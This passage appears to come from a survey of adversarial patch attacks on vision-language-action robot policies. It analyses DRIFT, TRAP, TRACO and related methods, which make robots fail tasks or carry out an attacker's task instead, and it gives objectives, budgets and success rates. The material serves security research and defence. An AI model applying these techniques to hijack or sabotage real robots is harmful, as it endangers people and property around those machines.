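A_{τ+0.1} = A_τ + 0.1 × v(A_τ, o, τ).

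The images enter through o. The vision stage and backbone process them once per query and store the results, which the action expert reads at all ten steps. A perturbed image therefore affects all ten velocities, even if the attacker computed the perturbation from only one of them.

Many pairs of action and noise can produce the same mixture. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training error is lowest when the network outputs the average of A − z over these pairs. At τ = 0, the mixture is pure noise, so it contains no information about the action. The ideal first velocity is therefore the average demonstrated action for this observation, minus z.

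### How an early error carries through

If an action is a single number and every demonstration from the current view uses 0.4, the ideal velocity at a point x is (0.4 − x)/(1 − τ). From a starting noise of 0.1, the velocity is 0.3 at every step, and x reaches 0.4 after ten steps. If the first velocity is wrong by −2 and the policy computes all later ones from a clean image, x is −0.07 instead of 0.13 after one step. The later velocities still point towards 0.4, so the error is gone by the end.

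The result changes if the demonstrations go around an obstacle on either side, with −1 for left and +1 for right, equally often. The ideal velocity is now

(tanh(τx/(1 − τ)²) − x)/(1 − τ),

where the tanh term is the average of the two actions, weighted by how well each fits x. From the same starting noise of 0.1, a clean run ends at +1. If the first velocity is wrong by −2, x drops to −0.11 and the run ends at −1. The table shows the distance between the clean and disturbed runs:

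| After step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct action | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Two possible actions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 2.00 |

With two possible actions, the error first shrinks and then grows tenfold. It also has to exceed a threshold to change the final action. An error of −0.8 in the first velocity would leave x just above 0, and the run would still end at +1.

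Real policies show signs of both shrinking and growing errors. Tae and Lee gave π0 a patched image at one early step and a clean image at all the others. The resulting velocity deviation first shrank and then grew about threefold. Rautela found that near the end of π0.5's generation process, small errors shrink quickly in some directions. That analysis covers only shrinking directions, so errors in other directions could still grow.

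### Do flow-matching policies resist attack better?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, compared three policies on LIBERO under 17 disturbances of the images, actions, instructions and surroundings. They conclude that π0 is the most robust. Its average success rate was about 28 points above OpenVLA's and 5.1 points above that of π0-FAST, which has the same backbone but outputs tokens. Some of the success rates, in per cent, are:

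| Disturbance | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the image | 51.4 | 0.8 |
| White or black pixels | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Blur | 93.7 | 59.3 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 22.3 |
| Constant error added to the actions | 23.0 | 11.8 |
| Synonyms in the instruction | 78.7 | 57.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 34.4 |

The comparison with OpenVLA does not isolate the effect of flow matching, because the two policies also differ in their backbones, cameras and clean success rates. π0-FAST is a better comparison, but π0 was already 8.7 points ahead of it in Fei and colleagues' clean LIBERO results, so a 5.1-point lead under disturbance may reflect better ordinary performance. Guo and colleagues' tests provide better evidence, because π0's lead over π0-FAST widened as they gradually increased the noise on the images and actions.

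None of the 17 test disturbances used the policy's gradients, so the ranking covers noise and ordinary corruptions and is weak evidence about white-box attacks. Earlier attacks seemed to support the ranking: Xu and colleagues' patches made OpenVLA fail in every rollout but π0 in fewer than half. Tae and Lee argue that this apparent robustness is largely an artefact, because earlier attacks targeted the visual features or the final actions and ignored the velocity field that produces those actions.

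### A forerunner for diffusion policies

The idea of attacking a single step had already worked on diffusion policies, which also turn noise into actions but use a network that predicts the noise to remove. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, take a good action chunk A, add noise n for a randomly chosen step k, and perturb the image to maximise

‖n̂(A + n, k, o′) − n‖²,

where n̂ is the network's prediction and o′ the perturbed observation. Each gradient needs one pass through the network instead of the whole chain of steps. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces A with a chosen action and minimises the same error.

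They compared this with attacks on the final action in a simulated task of lifting a block. Each attack computed a new perturbation for every query, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) and 50 steps:

| Attack | Time per query | Success, untargeted | Success, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final action, full chain | about 70 s | 100% | 52% |
| Final action, chain of 8 steps | about 6 s | 90% | 24% |
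| Noise prediction at one step | 1.3–1.8 s | 62% | 2% |

The policy succeeded every time on clean images and under random noise. "Targeted" means the attacker aimed for the maximum value of every action component, but the table shows only whether the robot lifted the block. In a pushing task, the attacks on the final action were as effective as the single-step attack but slower.

An attacker can reuse one fixed perturbation for every query. On a task of moving a can between bins, this cut success from 92% to 8%, while random noise left it at 88%. Policies that used a convolutional network to generate actions were harder to attack than those that used a transformer. On the lifting task, one convolutional policy still succeeded in every rollout under all the attacks that changed the whole image.

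Chen and colleagues suspect that the attack works mainly through the visual encoder, because a successful attack moved the encoder's features much farther than an unsuccessful one. This is weak evidence, since the two attacks targeted policies for different tasks, and any image attack has to change the features to affect the actions.

### DRIFT: a patch optimised on the first step

DRIFT, Tae and Lee's attack, compares the first velocity for a patched observation o′ with the first velocity for the clean one. Both start from the same noise, and PGD increases

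‖v(z, o′, 0) − v(z, o, 0)‖²,

averaged over recorded frames. The same 32-pixel patch, about 2% of the wrist camera's image and 2–3 cm wide in reality, serves for all four suites.

On π0, the relative ASR was at least 99.6% on every suite and averaged 99.8%, compared with 13.2% for the attack on the final actions, which uses the gradient through all ten steps. The attack on π0.5 required a 64-pixel patch, about 8% of the image, and reached 99.3%. Flow matching by itself therefore does not protect a policy from white-box attacks.

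It is less clear why the first step is enough. Tae and Lee argue that the remaining steps amplify an early error, an idea they take from *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026). *FlowHijack* retrains a policy to respond to a trigger, whereas DRIFT leaves the weights unchanged. Amplification may not be the only cause, because the patch stays in the image throughout the process and all ten steps use altered features.

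A simpler explanation is that DRIFT attacks the action itself, using little compute. In an ideal policy, the first velocity is the average action minus the noise. The noise cancels in DRIFT's objective, which leaves the squared distance between the average actions for the patched and clean observations. Experiments by Sujit and colleagues support this explanation. On the three shorter LIBERO suites, π0.5 succeeded in 98.9% of rollouts with one Euler step and 98.5% with ten. On LIBERO-Long, it succeeded in 94.4% with either. Its first velocity therefore nearly always gives a usable action chunk. Running π0.5 with one step and DRIFT's patch would show whether the attack needs amplification in later steps.

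When Tae and Lee optimised patches on one step at a time, targeting any one of the first six steps made π0 fail almost every task, but targeting any of the last four had almost no effect. By those later steps, the partly formed action may already carry much of the information from the image. They chose the first step because it leaves the most steps for an error to grow and requires the least computation.

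### Why more steps can make a weaker patch

Attacking any one of the early steps works, but attacking several at once was less effective in the main tests. Adding up the objectives for the first three steps reduced the average ASR on π0 from 99.8% to 77.5%, and using five steps gave 79.7%. Tae and Lee attribute the drop to conflicting gradients.

Suppose the patch has two pixel values, and the gradient is (3, 1) for one step's objective and (−4, 1) for another's. The sum is (−1, 2), so PGD lowers the first value and raises the second. To first order, changing each value by one unit in this way reduces the first of these objectives by 2 and increases the other by 5. In the actual policy, the first step's gradient points in a similar direction to those of neighbouring steps but partly opposes the last step's, with a cosine of −0.35.

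To test the explanation, Tae and Lee used PCGrad, a method that removes the parts of gradients that oppose one another. Their supplementary results also give the share of the gradients' combined length that survives when they are added up:

| Steps in the objective | Length that survives | ASR, plain sum | ASR with PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 88% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 45% | 14.9% | 30.9% |

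PCGrad's success with three and five steps supports the explanation, but conflict between gradients is unlikely to be the only cause. With three steps, only 6% of the gradients' length cancels, and PGD uses the sign of the gradient, not its length. The three-step result is also unstable. It is 77.5% in the main test and 92% in the supplement. In the main test, its standard deviation across three seeds was 27.7 points on LIBERO-Goal, so some patches probably worked well while others did not. With ten steps, PCGrad recovers only a small part of the attack's lost strength.

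The objective may be another reason. If the clean and attacked runs start from the same noise, the difference between their final action chunks is the average of their ten velocity differences. An attack that adds up the squared sizes of these differences ignores their direction. For example, if the patch changes the first five velocities by +1 and the last five by −1, the objective is large but the final action is unchanged. In the one-action example above, the later velocities differ from those of the clean run because they correct the early error. These corrections would increase the objective of an attack on all ten steps, but not that of an attack on the first step alone.

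### A sharp threshold and a closed gripper

Raising the limit on changes to the patch's starting image from 0.05 to 0.1 increases DRIFT's ASR from at most 8.2% to 97%. A greyscale patch is less conspicuous against the dark gripper and can also reach 100%, but it needs a limit about twice as high.

Tae and Lee attribute the threshold to the growth of early errors, as in the two-action example, where an error of −0.8 has no effect and one of −1 reverses the result. The gripper may also contribute, because a small change can switch it.

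In five LIBERO-Spatial episodes, the patched policy closed the gripper within the first seven control steps (3.8 on average). Without the patch, the gripper closed around step 46, when the arm had reached the bowl. With the patch, the arm kept moving, by 40.6 cm on average, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm. Closing early may itself have sent the arm the wrong way, because the policy also receives the robot's own state, and in the demonstrations a closed gripper usually means that the arm has picked something up and should carry it away.

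This failure also helps explain why DRIFT's patch can make π0 fail almost every task with a NAD of only 8.5%. Fully reversing the gripper command without changing the other six components gives a NAD of one seventh, or 14.3%. Doing so in 60% of queries would give about 8.6%. The arm's path changed too, so the gripper cannot account for all of the discrepancy, but because NAD is an average, it can be small even when the error in one component is large enough to make the task fail.

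Tae and Lee measured attention in one π0 task to see whether the patch also changes how the policy processes the instruction. Without the patch, 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image fell on the area where the patch would go. With the patch, the share was 28–33% over three early queries. The patch evidently draws attention away from the rest of the image, but this does not show that the shift causes the gripper to close.

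### Attacking the endpoint and the path together

The Tau-Path Coupled Attack combines the two targets that DRIFT treats as alternatives. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, test it on π0.5 with five flow steps. Leaving out some smaller terms, the attacker maximises

endpoint distance + w × average size of the velocity differences.

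The endpoint distance covers the five actions that the robot executes before its next query. The weight w rises from 0.24 to at most 0.60 as this distance grows, so that the attack moves the actions first. The control sets w to zero and targets only the endpoint.

This attacker can change every pixel by up to 3/255 and computes a new perturbation at every query, using 40 PGD steps. The table gives the drop in success rate, in percentage points, for three LIBERO-Spatial tasks:

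| Task | Budget | Endpoint and path | Endpoint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/255 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 91 | 87 |
| 1 | 1/255 | 38 | 17 |
| 2 | 2/255 | 35 | 22 |
| 2 | 1/255 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/255 | 47 | 43 |
| 3 | 1/255 | 5 | 0 |

Random noise at 3/255 caused no drop on task 1. Adding the path consistently moved the actions farther, by 36% at 3/255 on task 1 and by 129% at 1/255. Its benefit for task failure is less certain, because each figure comes from only eight or nine seeds with a few rollouts each, and the significance tests cover the movement of the actions rather than task failure. The PGD step of 0.007 is nearly twice the smallest budget of 1/255, so smaller steps might strengthen both attacks at that budget.

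The results support Tae and Lee's claim that the velocities are useful to an attacker, but not their claim that including more steps generally weakens an attack. They also show that an attack on the final action can work very well. The control ignores the path and still made π0.5 fail almost every rollout of task 1 at 3/255, whereas the endpoint attack in the DRIFT tests reached only 30.5% on the same model with a 64-pixel patch. Ignoring the velocity field therefore can't be the general reason earlier attacks failed.

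The two settings differ enough for both sets of results to be right. DRIFT must find one small patch that works on hundreds of frames, so gradients from different steps and images conflict over the same few thousand pixel values. Pan and colleagues fit a perturbation to each new observation and can use every pixel. Their endpoint term also counters the cancellation problem, because velocity differences that cancel do not increase it. Pan and colleagues did not try the first step alone, and Tae and Lee did not combine the path with the endpoint. Comparing all of these objectives on one policy, with the same kind of perturbation and amount of computation, would show whether the first step is the best target or just the easiest one for a universal patch.

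## From a wrong action to a failed or redirected task

After a wrong action, a policy may steer back on course. It may also reach a view that its demonstrations do not cover, respond badly, and move further off course, so that its errors compound.

Even if mistakes are rare, their effect depends heavily on whether the policy recovers. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of leaving its normal path at each of 100 steps. It spends 0.1 steps off the path on average if it always gets back by the next step, but about 5 if it never gets back, because it stays off the path for all the remaining steps. For a mistake rate ε and T steps, these averages are εT and roughly εT²/2.

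### Damage that outlasts the patch

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu and colleagues also varied how long an EDPA patch stayed in OpenVLA-OFT's two camera images before removing it. At the end of a chosen action chunk, they saved the simulation state, removed the patch and let the policy continue for the rest of its normal time limit. LIBERO's standard snapshot omits some details, such as the gripper's current command, so a resumed rollout can diverge from the original. They added the missing details and checked that a replay produced exactly the same actions and outcome.

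Two of their controls help to separate the effect of the patch from simpler causes. One uses a random patch. The other uses clean images but adds errors to the actions, as large as those the EDPA patch caused at the same point and in one random direction throughout the rollout. The table gives the success rate after removal, in per cent:

| Patch or errors removed | Long, EDPA | Long, errors in one direction | Long, random patch | Goal, EDPA | Goal, errors in one direction | Goal, random patch |
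|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at onset | 77.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 chunk later | 70.7 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| 2 chunks later | 64.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 75.0 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| 5 chunks later | 36.2 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 |

The same rollouts all succeeded without disturbance. When the EDPA patch stayed in place throughout, the success rate was 9.0% on Long and 20.0% on Goal, so removing it after five chunks lets only some of the rollouts recover.

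"Onset" is when the patch begins to shift the actions clearly more than a random patch does, for two chunks in a row. On LIBERO-Long, this typically happens at step 58, almost three seconds into the rollout. The patch is in the image before then, so it has usually been there for more than the two seconds that five chunks last. Smaller errors before onset may explain why recovery is already down to 77.9% in the first row.

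It is less clear why the robot fails to recover. No object left the workspace, and every failure was a timeout. Wu and colleagues conclude that the patch mostly leads the robot into states from which it cannot finish in time, without changing the scene irreversibly. But an object can tip over or slide out of reach without leaving the workspace. On LIBERO-Long, the attacked arm also touched the scene for 8.9 steps on average, compared with 3.9 under a random patch. Repeating the test with a longer time limit would show whether the robot needs more time or cannot finish at all.

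On LIBERO-Long, the errors caused by the EDPA patch point in similar directions from one chunk to the next, with an average cosine of 0.81, compared with 0.37 for the random patch. This consistency is also not enough to explain the damage, because the policy recovers far more often from errors in a single fixed direction than from the patch's errors. The harm probably depends on where the errors push the arm relative to the objects, which none of the controls reproduces.

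The original OpenVLA recovers even less often. After the same two seconds, it completed 3.0% of LIBERO-Long rollouts following an EDPA patch and 42.4% following a random one. This comparison used only 33 rollouts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### Attackers who see only the beginning

If early errors can ruin a task, an attacker may not need to know how the rest of it goes. In their 2026 study of partly observed trajectories, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 frames, which is half a second to two seconds of simulated time. The attack has four steps:

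1. In the last observed frame, the attacker finds the block of 3 by 3 image tiles that gets the most attention from the words of the instruction. The patch goes there and covers 42 by 42 pixels.
2. The attacker extends the gripper's path so far in 100 random directions and picks the direction that bends the path most sharply.
3. Over 50 iterations, the attacker optimises the patch on the observed frames. One part of the loss moves the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from its usual place. The other turns the predicted movement towards the chosen direction.
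4. The finished patch stays in every later frame.

The study compares this with the attacks on action tokens from 2024, giving them the same frames and number of iterations. These are the average failure rates for OpenVLA over the four LIBERO suites, in per cent:

| Frames seen | New attack | UADA | UPA | TMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.7 | 23.6 | 34.1 | 33.1 |
| 20 | 72.7 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
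| 30 | 81.0 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| 40 | 80.7 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 |

With 30 frames, the average failure rate falls to 64% without the attention part of the loss and 67% without the direction part. The attack also works on Hume, a VLA with a different architecture, where 30 frames gave an average failure rate of 84%.

Many rollouts that still succeeded took longer. Wang and colleagues report a score that counts a failure as 1 and a delayed success as the share of its spare time that it used up. For patches made from 30 frames, this score averages 89.3%, compared with a failure rate of 81.0%, so the successful rollouts used up roughly 44% of their spare time on average. In the examples shown, a UPA patch knocked the arm off course only briefly, while the new patch kept deflecting the arm as it moved back on course. Recovery was easiest on LIBERO-Spatial, where the movements are short, and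 patches made from ten frames caused only 33.4% of rollouts to fail.

The advantage over the older attacks is hard to judge because they had only 50 iterations here, far fewer than in the 2024 study, where tasks failed much more often under them. The baseline is also uncertain. On LIBERO-Long, task failure rates under the older attacks with ten frames are 12.0% to 37.3%, but OpenVLA usually fails about 46% of these tasks with no attack. Either this study counted only rollouts that succeed without a patch, or its version of OpenVLA was better than usual.

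Timing is another obstacle, because making a patch takes about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, while a LIBERO-Spatial rollout lasts at most 37 seconds at OpenVLA's six steps a second. An attacker would have to place the patch during a later attempt at the same task or find a much faster method.

### When an attack makes the robot succeed

A disturbance can also knock a policy out of a bad habit. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked the public OpenVLA model on four of SimplerEnv's Google Robot tasks. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 at every pixel and used either one gradient step or ten PGD steps, with 60 rollouts per task and condition. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points:

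| Task | One step | Ten PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | −5 | −20 |
| Move one object near another | +6.7 | −20 |
| Open drawer | −35 | −45 |
| Pick up Coke can | +28 | +33 |

On the first three tasks, PGD cut the average success rate from 55% to about 27%. On the Coke can task, it raised success from 10% to about 43%, which would be a relative ASR of −330%. Trinh and colleagues attribute the rise to the attack disrupting whatever made the policy fail, and they leave the task out of their comparisons. Any change to the image might have had this effect, so testing random noise of the same size would show whether the gradients contributed to the rise.

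The drops on the other tasks are modest compared with those on LIBERO, where ADVLA, with six steps and half the budget, made OpenVLA fail every rollout. The two studies used different weights, scenes and losses, so the comparison does not show that policies are harder to attack in SimplerEnv.

### TRAP: redirecting a policy through its reasoning

Making the robot complete a different task is much harder than making it fail. Suppose a task has four stages (reach, grasp, carry and release) that succeed or fail independently, with no second tries. An attack that gets each stage of the attacker's task right 90% of the time completes that task in 66% of rollouts. An attack that spoils each stage of the user's task only half the time makes 94% of rollouts fail.

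The TRAP attack by Huang and colleagues targets policies that produce an intermediate result, called chain-of-thought reasoning, before they act. This result differs across the three policies they tested. MolmoAct predicts a path for the gripper across the image, GraspVLA predicts a box around the object to pick up, and InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words.

They first tested whether the reasoning or the instruction has more influence on the action. They generated the reasoning for one task and then gave the policy the instruction for another. GraspVLA did what the reasoning indicated in 94.2% of rollouts and never followed the instruction. Neither dominated in MolmoAct, which completed the reasoning's task in 12.9% of rollouts and the instruction's in 16.3%, compared with 50.4% when both were for the same task.

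To build a patch, the attacker runs the policy on clean images with the attacker's instruction and records its reasoning and actions. The attacker then optimises the patch to minimise

−log P(recorded reasoning | patched image, user's instruction) + λ × action loss,

with λ set to 1 or 2. The action loss is the cross-entropy for MolmoAct's action tokens and the squared distance between trajectories for the other two policies, which generate continuous actions.

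Because the standard scenes contain few objects, Huang and colleagues built new ones from the benchmarks' own objects. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task, in per cent, on the layouts used for optimisation:

| Patch optimised for | MolmoAct, SimplerEnv | InstructVLA, SimplerEnv | GraspVLA, LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (random noise) | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| actions | 9.7 | 6.8 | 0 |
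| reasoning | 49.5 | 4.0 | 69.0 |
| both (TRAP) | 48.1 | 33.7 | 75.8 |

For MolmoAct and GraspVLA, most of the attack's effect comes from changing the reasoning. For InstructVLA, the attack needs to target both reasoning and actions. With a patch optimised only for reasoning, InstructVLA could write the attacker's subtask but often failed to carry it out, because its actions collapsed into repeating one movement.

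Redirecting the robot to another task also took a larger patch than disrupting its original one. With a patch covering about 1.9% of the image, MolmoAct mostly did what the user asked. At 2.6% it hardly moved, and it switched to the attacker's task only with larger patches.

Covering part of the patch also weakens TRAP. Hiding the central 10% reduced the attack's success rate to 2.8% on MolmoAct, 20.0% on InstructVLA and 0% on GraspVLA. In a closed loop, the arm may cover the patch as it reaches across the table.

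### TRACO: new targets for the states the robot reaches

TRAP's targets stay fixed even after the patch has moved the arm away from the recorded path. If the recorded action is to move 3 cm forward and close the gripper, but the arm is now 2 cm too far left, copying that action closes the gripper beside the object.

TRACO, by Ye and colleagues, replaces the fixed targets with new ones after every round:

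1. The attacker runs the policy with the user's instruction and the current perturbation, and records the states it reaches and their clean images.
2. The attacker finds the point at which progress on the attacker's task stops.
3. For that state and selected earlier ones, the attacker gives the same policy the clean image and the attacker's instruction. Its answers become the new targets.
4. The attacker updates the perturbation so that the policy's output for the perturbed image and the user's instruction moves closer to these targets. Each round has 30 updates for a global perturbation and 100 for a patch.
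5. The attacker repeats the cycle for up to 15 rounds, or 10 for a patch, and keeps the perturbation that redirected the most rollouts.

The attacker thus learns from the policy's responses to queries. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses similar queries to search for a harmful rewording of the instruction instead of a change to the image.

TRACO finds where progress stops by comparing the gripper's position at a series of checkpoints with its position in a successful rollout of the attacker's task. On LIBERO, the gripper passes a checkpoint if it is within 4 cm of the reference position. If the distances at five checkpoints are 1, 2, 3, 9 and 3 cm, progress stops at the third. The fifth does not count because the gripper was too far away at the fourth.

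One perturbation has to serve for the whole rollout, so improving the grasp may spoil the approach that led to it. TRACO therefore minimises

½ × (F² + P²),

where F is the average mismatch with the targets at the points where progress stops and P is the average at the checkpoints before them. The gradient weights each group by its own mismatch. If F is 0.4 and P is 0.1, the stalled points get four times the weight, and this share falls as they improve.

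### TRACO's results

On LIBERO, the comparison method matches the policy's actions to fixed targets. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task on layouts that the attacker had not used, in per cent:

| Policy | Every pixel, fixed targets | Every pixel, TRACO | Patch, fixed targets | Patch, TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 45.6 | 79.6 | 54.0 | 67.2 |
| GR00T | 60.0 | 93.6 | 39.6 | 48.0 |
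| LangForce | 77.6 | 81.6 | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| FAST | 8.8 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 51.6 |
| OFT | 24.0 | 79.6 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Average | 43.2 | 75.9 | 46.2 | 50.6 |

PI, GR00T, FAST and OFT were built with the StarVLA toolkit, and each combines a Qwen vision-language model with the action output of the policy it is named after. On the layouts used to build the attack, TRACO raised the average from 46.9% to 85.2% for global perturbations at 8/255 and from 46.6% to 53.5% for patches.

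The fixed-target attack performed worse than TRACO despite using more computation. It had 8,000 updates and took about 396 minutes per task pair on PI, whereas TRACO needed at most 450 updates and about 89 minutes.

TRACO helps patches only a little, and sometimes not at all. The success rate of patch attacks hardly changed on LangForce and fell by about five points on OFT. Each figure comes from 250 rollouts, so the drop on OFT could be due to chance. But TRACO clearly did not help there, although it more than tripled the success of global perturbations on the same policy. A patch may be unable to produce some of the actions that the new targets require.

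In SimplerEnv, Ye and colleagues added TRACO to three patch attacks on InstructVLA. These are the success rates at the attacker's task, in per cent:

| Patch optimised for | Familiar layouts, fixed targets | Familiar layouts, TRACO | New layouts, fixed targets | New layouts, TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actions | 8.8 | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| reasoning | 11.2 | 30.4 | 10.4 | 20.0 |
| both (TRAP) | 64.0 | 72.8 | 44.0 | 53.6 |

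TRACO did not improve the action-only attack on new layouts, and its gains of 8.8 and 9.6 points for TRAP are uncertain. Each rate comes from 125 rollouts, and even if those were independent, differences this large would appear by chance about one time in eight. The evidence that TRACO helps is much stronger for global perturbations on LIBERO. TRAP's own rates are higher here than the 33.7% in the original study because the two studies used different pairs of tasks.

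In tests of TRACO's components on PI, global perturbations on familiar layouts succeeded 43.6% of the time with fixed targets and 58.4% with targets refreshed at randomly chosen states. Concentrating the refreshes on states where progress stops raised success to 89.2%. With refreshes concentrated this way, the robot got further from one round to the next in 61.6% of cases, compared with 27.5% for random states, and lost progress in 7.7%, compared with 21.9%. For patches, refreshing the targets added 14 percentage points, but concentrating on states where progress stops added only 5.

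Keeping targets from earlier rounds can weaken the attack. TRACO borrows from DAgger, a training method in which an expert labels the states that a learner reaches. DAgger keeps the labels from all rounds, but when Ye and colleagues kept all of TRACO's targets, the attack's success rate fell from 58.4% to 36.4%, below the result with fixed targets. This happened because the attack was partly optimized for states that the robot no longer visited.

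TRACO depends on the policy being able to do the attacker's task from wherever the perturbation has moved the arm. If it cannot, its outputs are poor targets. The progress measure also uses only the gripper's position, so an arm that follows the right path registers as making progress even if it hasn't grasped the object.

### Lower action error, worse attack

In Ye and colleagues' single-scene example, three perturbations outperformed TRACO's on recorded frames but led the arm further from the attacker's trajectory than TRACO's did, and failed.

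Averaging is one reason this can happen. Suppose a recording has 40 frames. Perturbation A has an error of 0.01 on 39 of them and 0.30 at the moment of grasping, while perturbation B has an error of 0.03 throughout. A's average error is about 0.017, lower than B's, but under A the robot misses the object and its later actions are useless. The other reason is that the recording leaves out the states the attacked robot reaches.

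Errors measured on those states are more informative. Ye and colleagues ran PI on new layouts with two global perturbations, one built with fixed targets and one with refreshed targets, and measured the action error of both on all the states reached under either one. Refreshing the targets reduced the mean squared action error by 30% overall and lowered it in 42 of 50 combinations of task and layout. The perturbation built with refreshed targets also redirected the robot more often, in 54.8% of rollouts compared with 35.2%.

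These results concern redirection, where the order and precision of the actions matter. A large error on recorded frames may still be a useful, though unreliable, sign that a patch will make a task fail.

### When the user rewords the instruction

TRACO uses a single wording of the user's instruction in all its rollouts during construction. Changing the wording made little difference on LIBERO. For global perturbations on familiar layouts, average success was 85.2% with the original wording, 81.2% with a paraphrase, and 85.6% with an extra sentence about the scene.

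On InstructVLA in SimplerEnv, TRAP with TRACO fell from 72.8% to 19.6% with a paraphrase and to 16.4% with extra context. TRAP alone fell from 64.0% to 24.4% and 16.8%, respectively, so TRACO's advantage disappeared.

The two tests differ in the policy, the benchmark and the type of perturbation, but the earlier TRAP experiments suggest that the policy matters most. With patches in SimplerEnv, paraphrasing cut success from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA but only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct. Huang and colleagues suspect that InstructVLA is more sensitive because it reasons in words, while MolmoAct reasons in paths across the image.

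A patch that works with any instruction is harder to make. Huang and colleagues optimised each patch over several different instructions. When the instructions had nothing to do with the scene, the robot completed the attacker's task in 21.0% to 65.0% of rollouts, depending on the policy. When the instructions were relevant to the scene, the rates fell to 25.0% for InstructVLA, 6.0% for GraspVLA and 0.7% for MolmoAct. In that case the patch has to override a request that the robot could carry out. The instructions described different tasks, though, and optimising over several wordings of the same task may be easier.

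## Whether perturbations carry over to other models and to real robots

An attacker who computes a patch on one model in simulation may want to use it for a different task, against a different model, or on a real robot. Each of these changes can weaken the patch for its own reasons:

- In a new task, the objects and the arm's path are different. They may hide the patch or leave it far from anything the robot has to handle.
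- A new model has different weights, and often a different visual encoder or action output. A patch that raises the probability of a stop token is useless against a policy that has no such token.
- The printer, the room's lighting and the camera's processing all change a printed patch's colours, and the camera may see it from an angle that the attacker did not expect.

### Other tasks on the same model

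DRIFT patches computed on LIBERO-Spatial work almost as well on the other three suites, but they always cover the same pixels of the wrist camera's image.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, put the patch in the scene instead. It is a 25 cm square, about as wide as a dinner plate, that lies under an object the robot has to move. They optimised two versions on LIBERO-Long against FastWAM, the policy built on a video model, and tested them on all four suites. FastWAM's success rates, in per cent, were:

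| Suite | No patch | Random patch | Two optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 93 | 42 | 9 and 11 |
| Object | 96 | 69 | 10 and 8 |
| Goal | 95 | 83 | 64 and 62 |
| Spatial | 98 | 55 | 58 and 49 |

The patches worked as well on LIBERO's Object suite as on the suite used to build them, but on the Spatial suite they did about as much harm as random pixels. Success on one new set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that the patches will work on another, even when the model stays the same.

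### Why a patch may fail on another model

Suppose that the outputs of two models respond linearly to the pixels, with gradient g for the attacker's model and h for the target. The attacker changes each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ, which shifts the target's output by

ε × [sign(g₁)h₁ + … + sign(gₙ)hₙ].

If the entries of g and h are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, this shift is on average ρ times the largest possible shift on the target. With a correlation of 0.1, a 64-pixel patch has on average a tenth of its largest possible effect, which is still about nine times the typical effect of random signs.

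A tenth may not be enough to make a task fail. DRIFT's sharp threshold on π0 showed that halving the permitted pixel changes can make a patch almost harmless. Near such a threshold, a patch that loses half its effect when transferred to a new model could cause almost no failures.

DRIFT does transfer poorly. Tae and Lee moved patches between π0 and π0.5, which both use flow matching, and measured these relative ASRs, in per cent:

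| Transfer | Patch | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 to π0.5 | 32 pixels | 4.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.2 | 0.4 |
| π0 to π0.5 | 64 pixels | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| π0.5 to π0 | 64 pixels | 19.4 | 23.7 | 14.3 | 41.4 | 24.7 |

The patches reach almost 100% on the model used to build them. The optimisation may contribute little to the 8.9% on π0.5, because same-sized patches of random pixels reached 6.5% there, and the small difference could be chance. Tae and Lee tested random pixels on π0 only at a patch size of 32 pixels, so the 24.7% there has no matching control.

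Redirection also transfers badly. Ye and colleagues tested patches built on InstructVLA against a variant that reads the robot's joint state and does not reason in words. On familiar layouts, the success rate fell from 72.8% to 12.0% for TRAP with TRACO and from 64.0% to 9.6% for TRAP alone.

### Attacks designed to transfer

*When Robots Obey the Patch* presents UPA-RFAS, an attack that needs the weights of only one substitute model. It pushes the features from the vision stage away from their clean values, on the theory that different policies represent images in similar ways. In the paper's measurements, a linear map from one policy's features explained about 65% of the variation in another's.

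If the target's features are the substitute's features multiplied by a matrix A, plus a remainder, then moving the substitute's features by a distance d moves the target's by at least

σ × d − r,

where σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any vector and r limits how much the remainder can change. With σ = 0.5, d = 10 and r = 2, the target's features move by at least 3. With σ = 0.1, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing. The paper's evidence is strongest for the directions in which the two models agree best, whereas σ depends on the direction in which they agree least. The target's features can also move without changing its actions.

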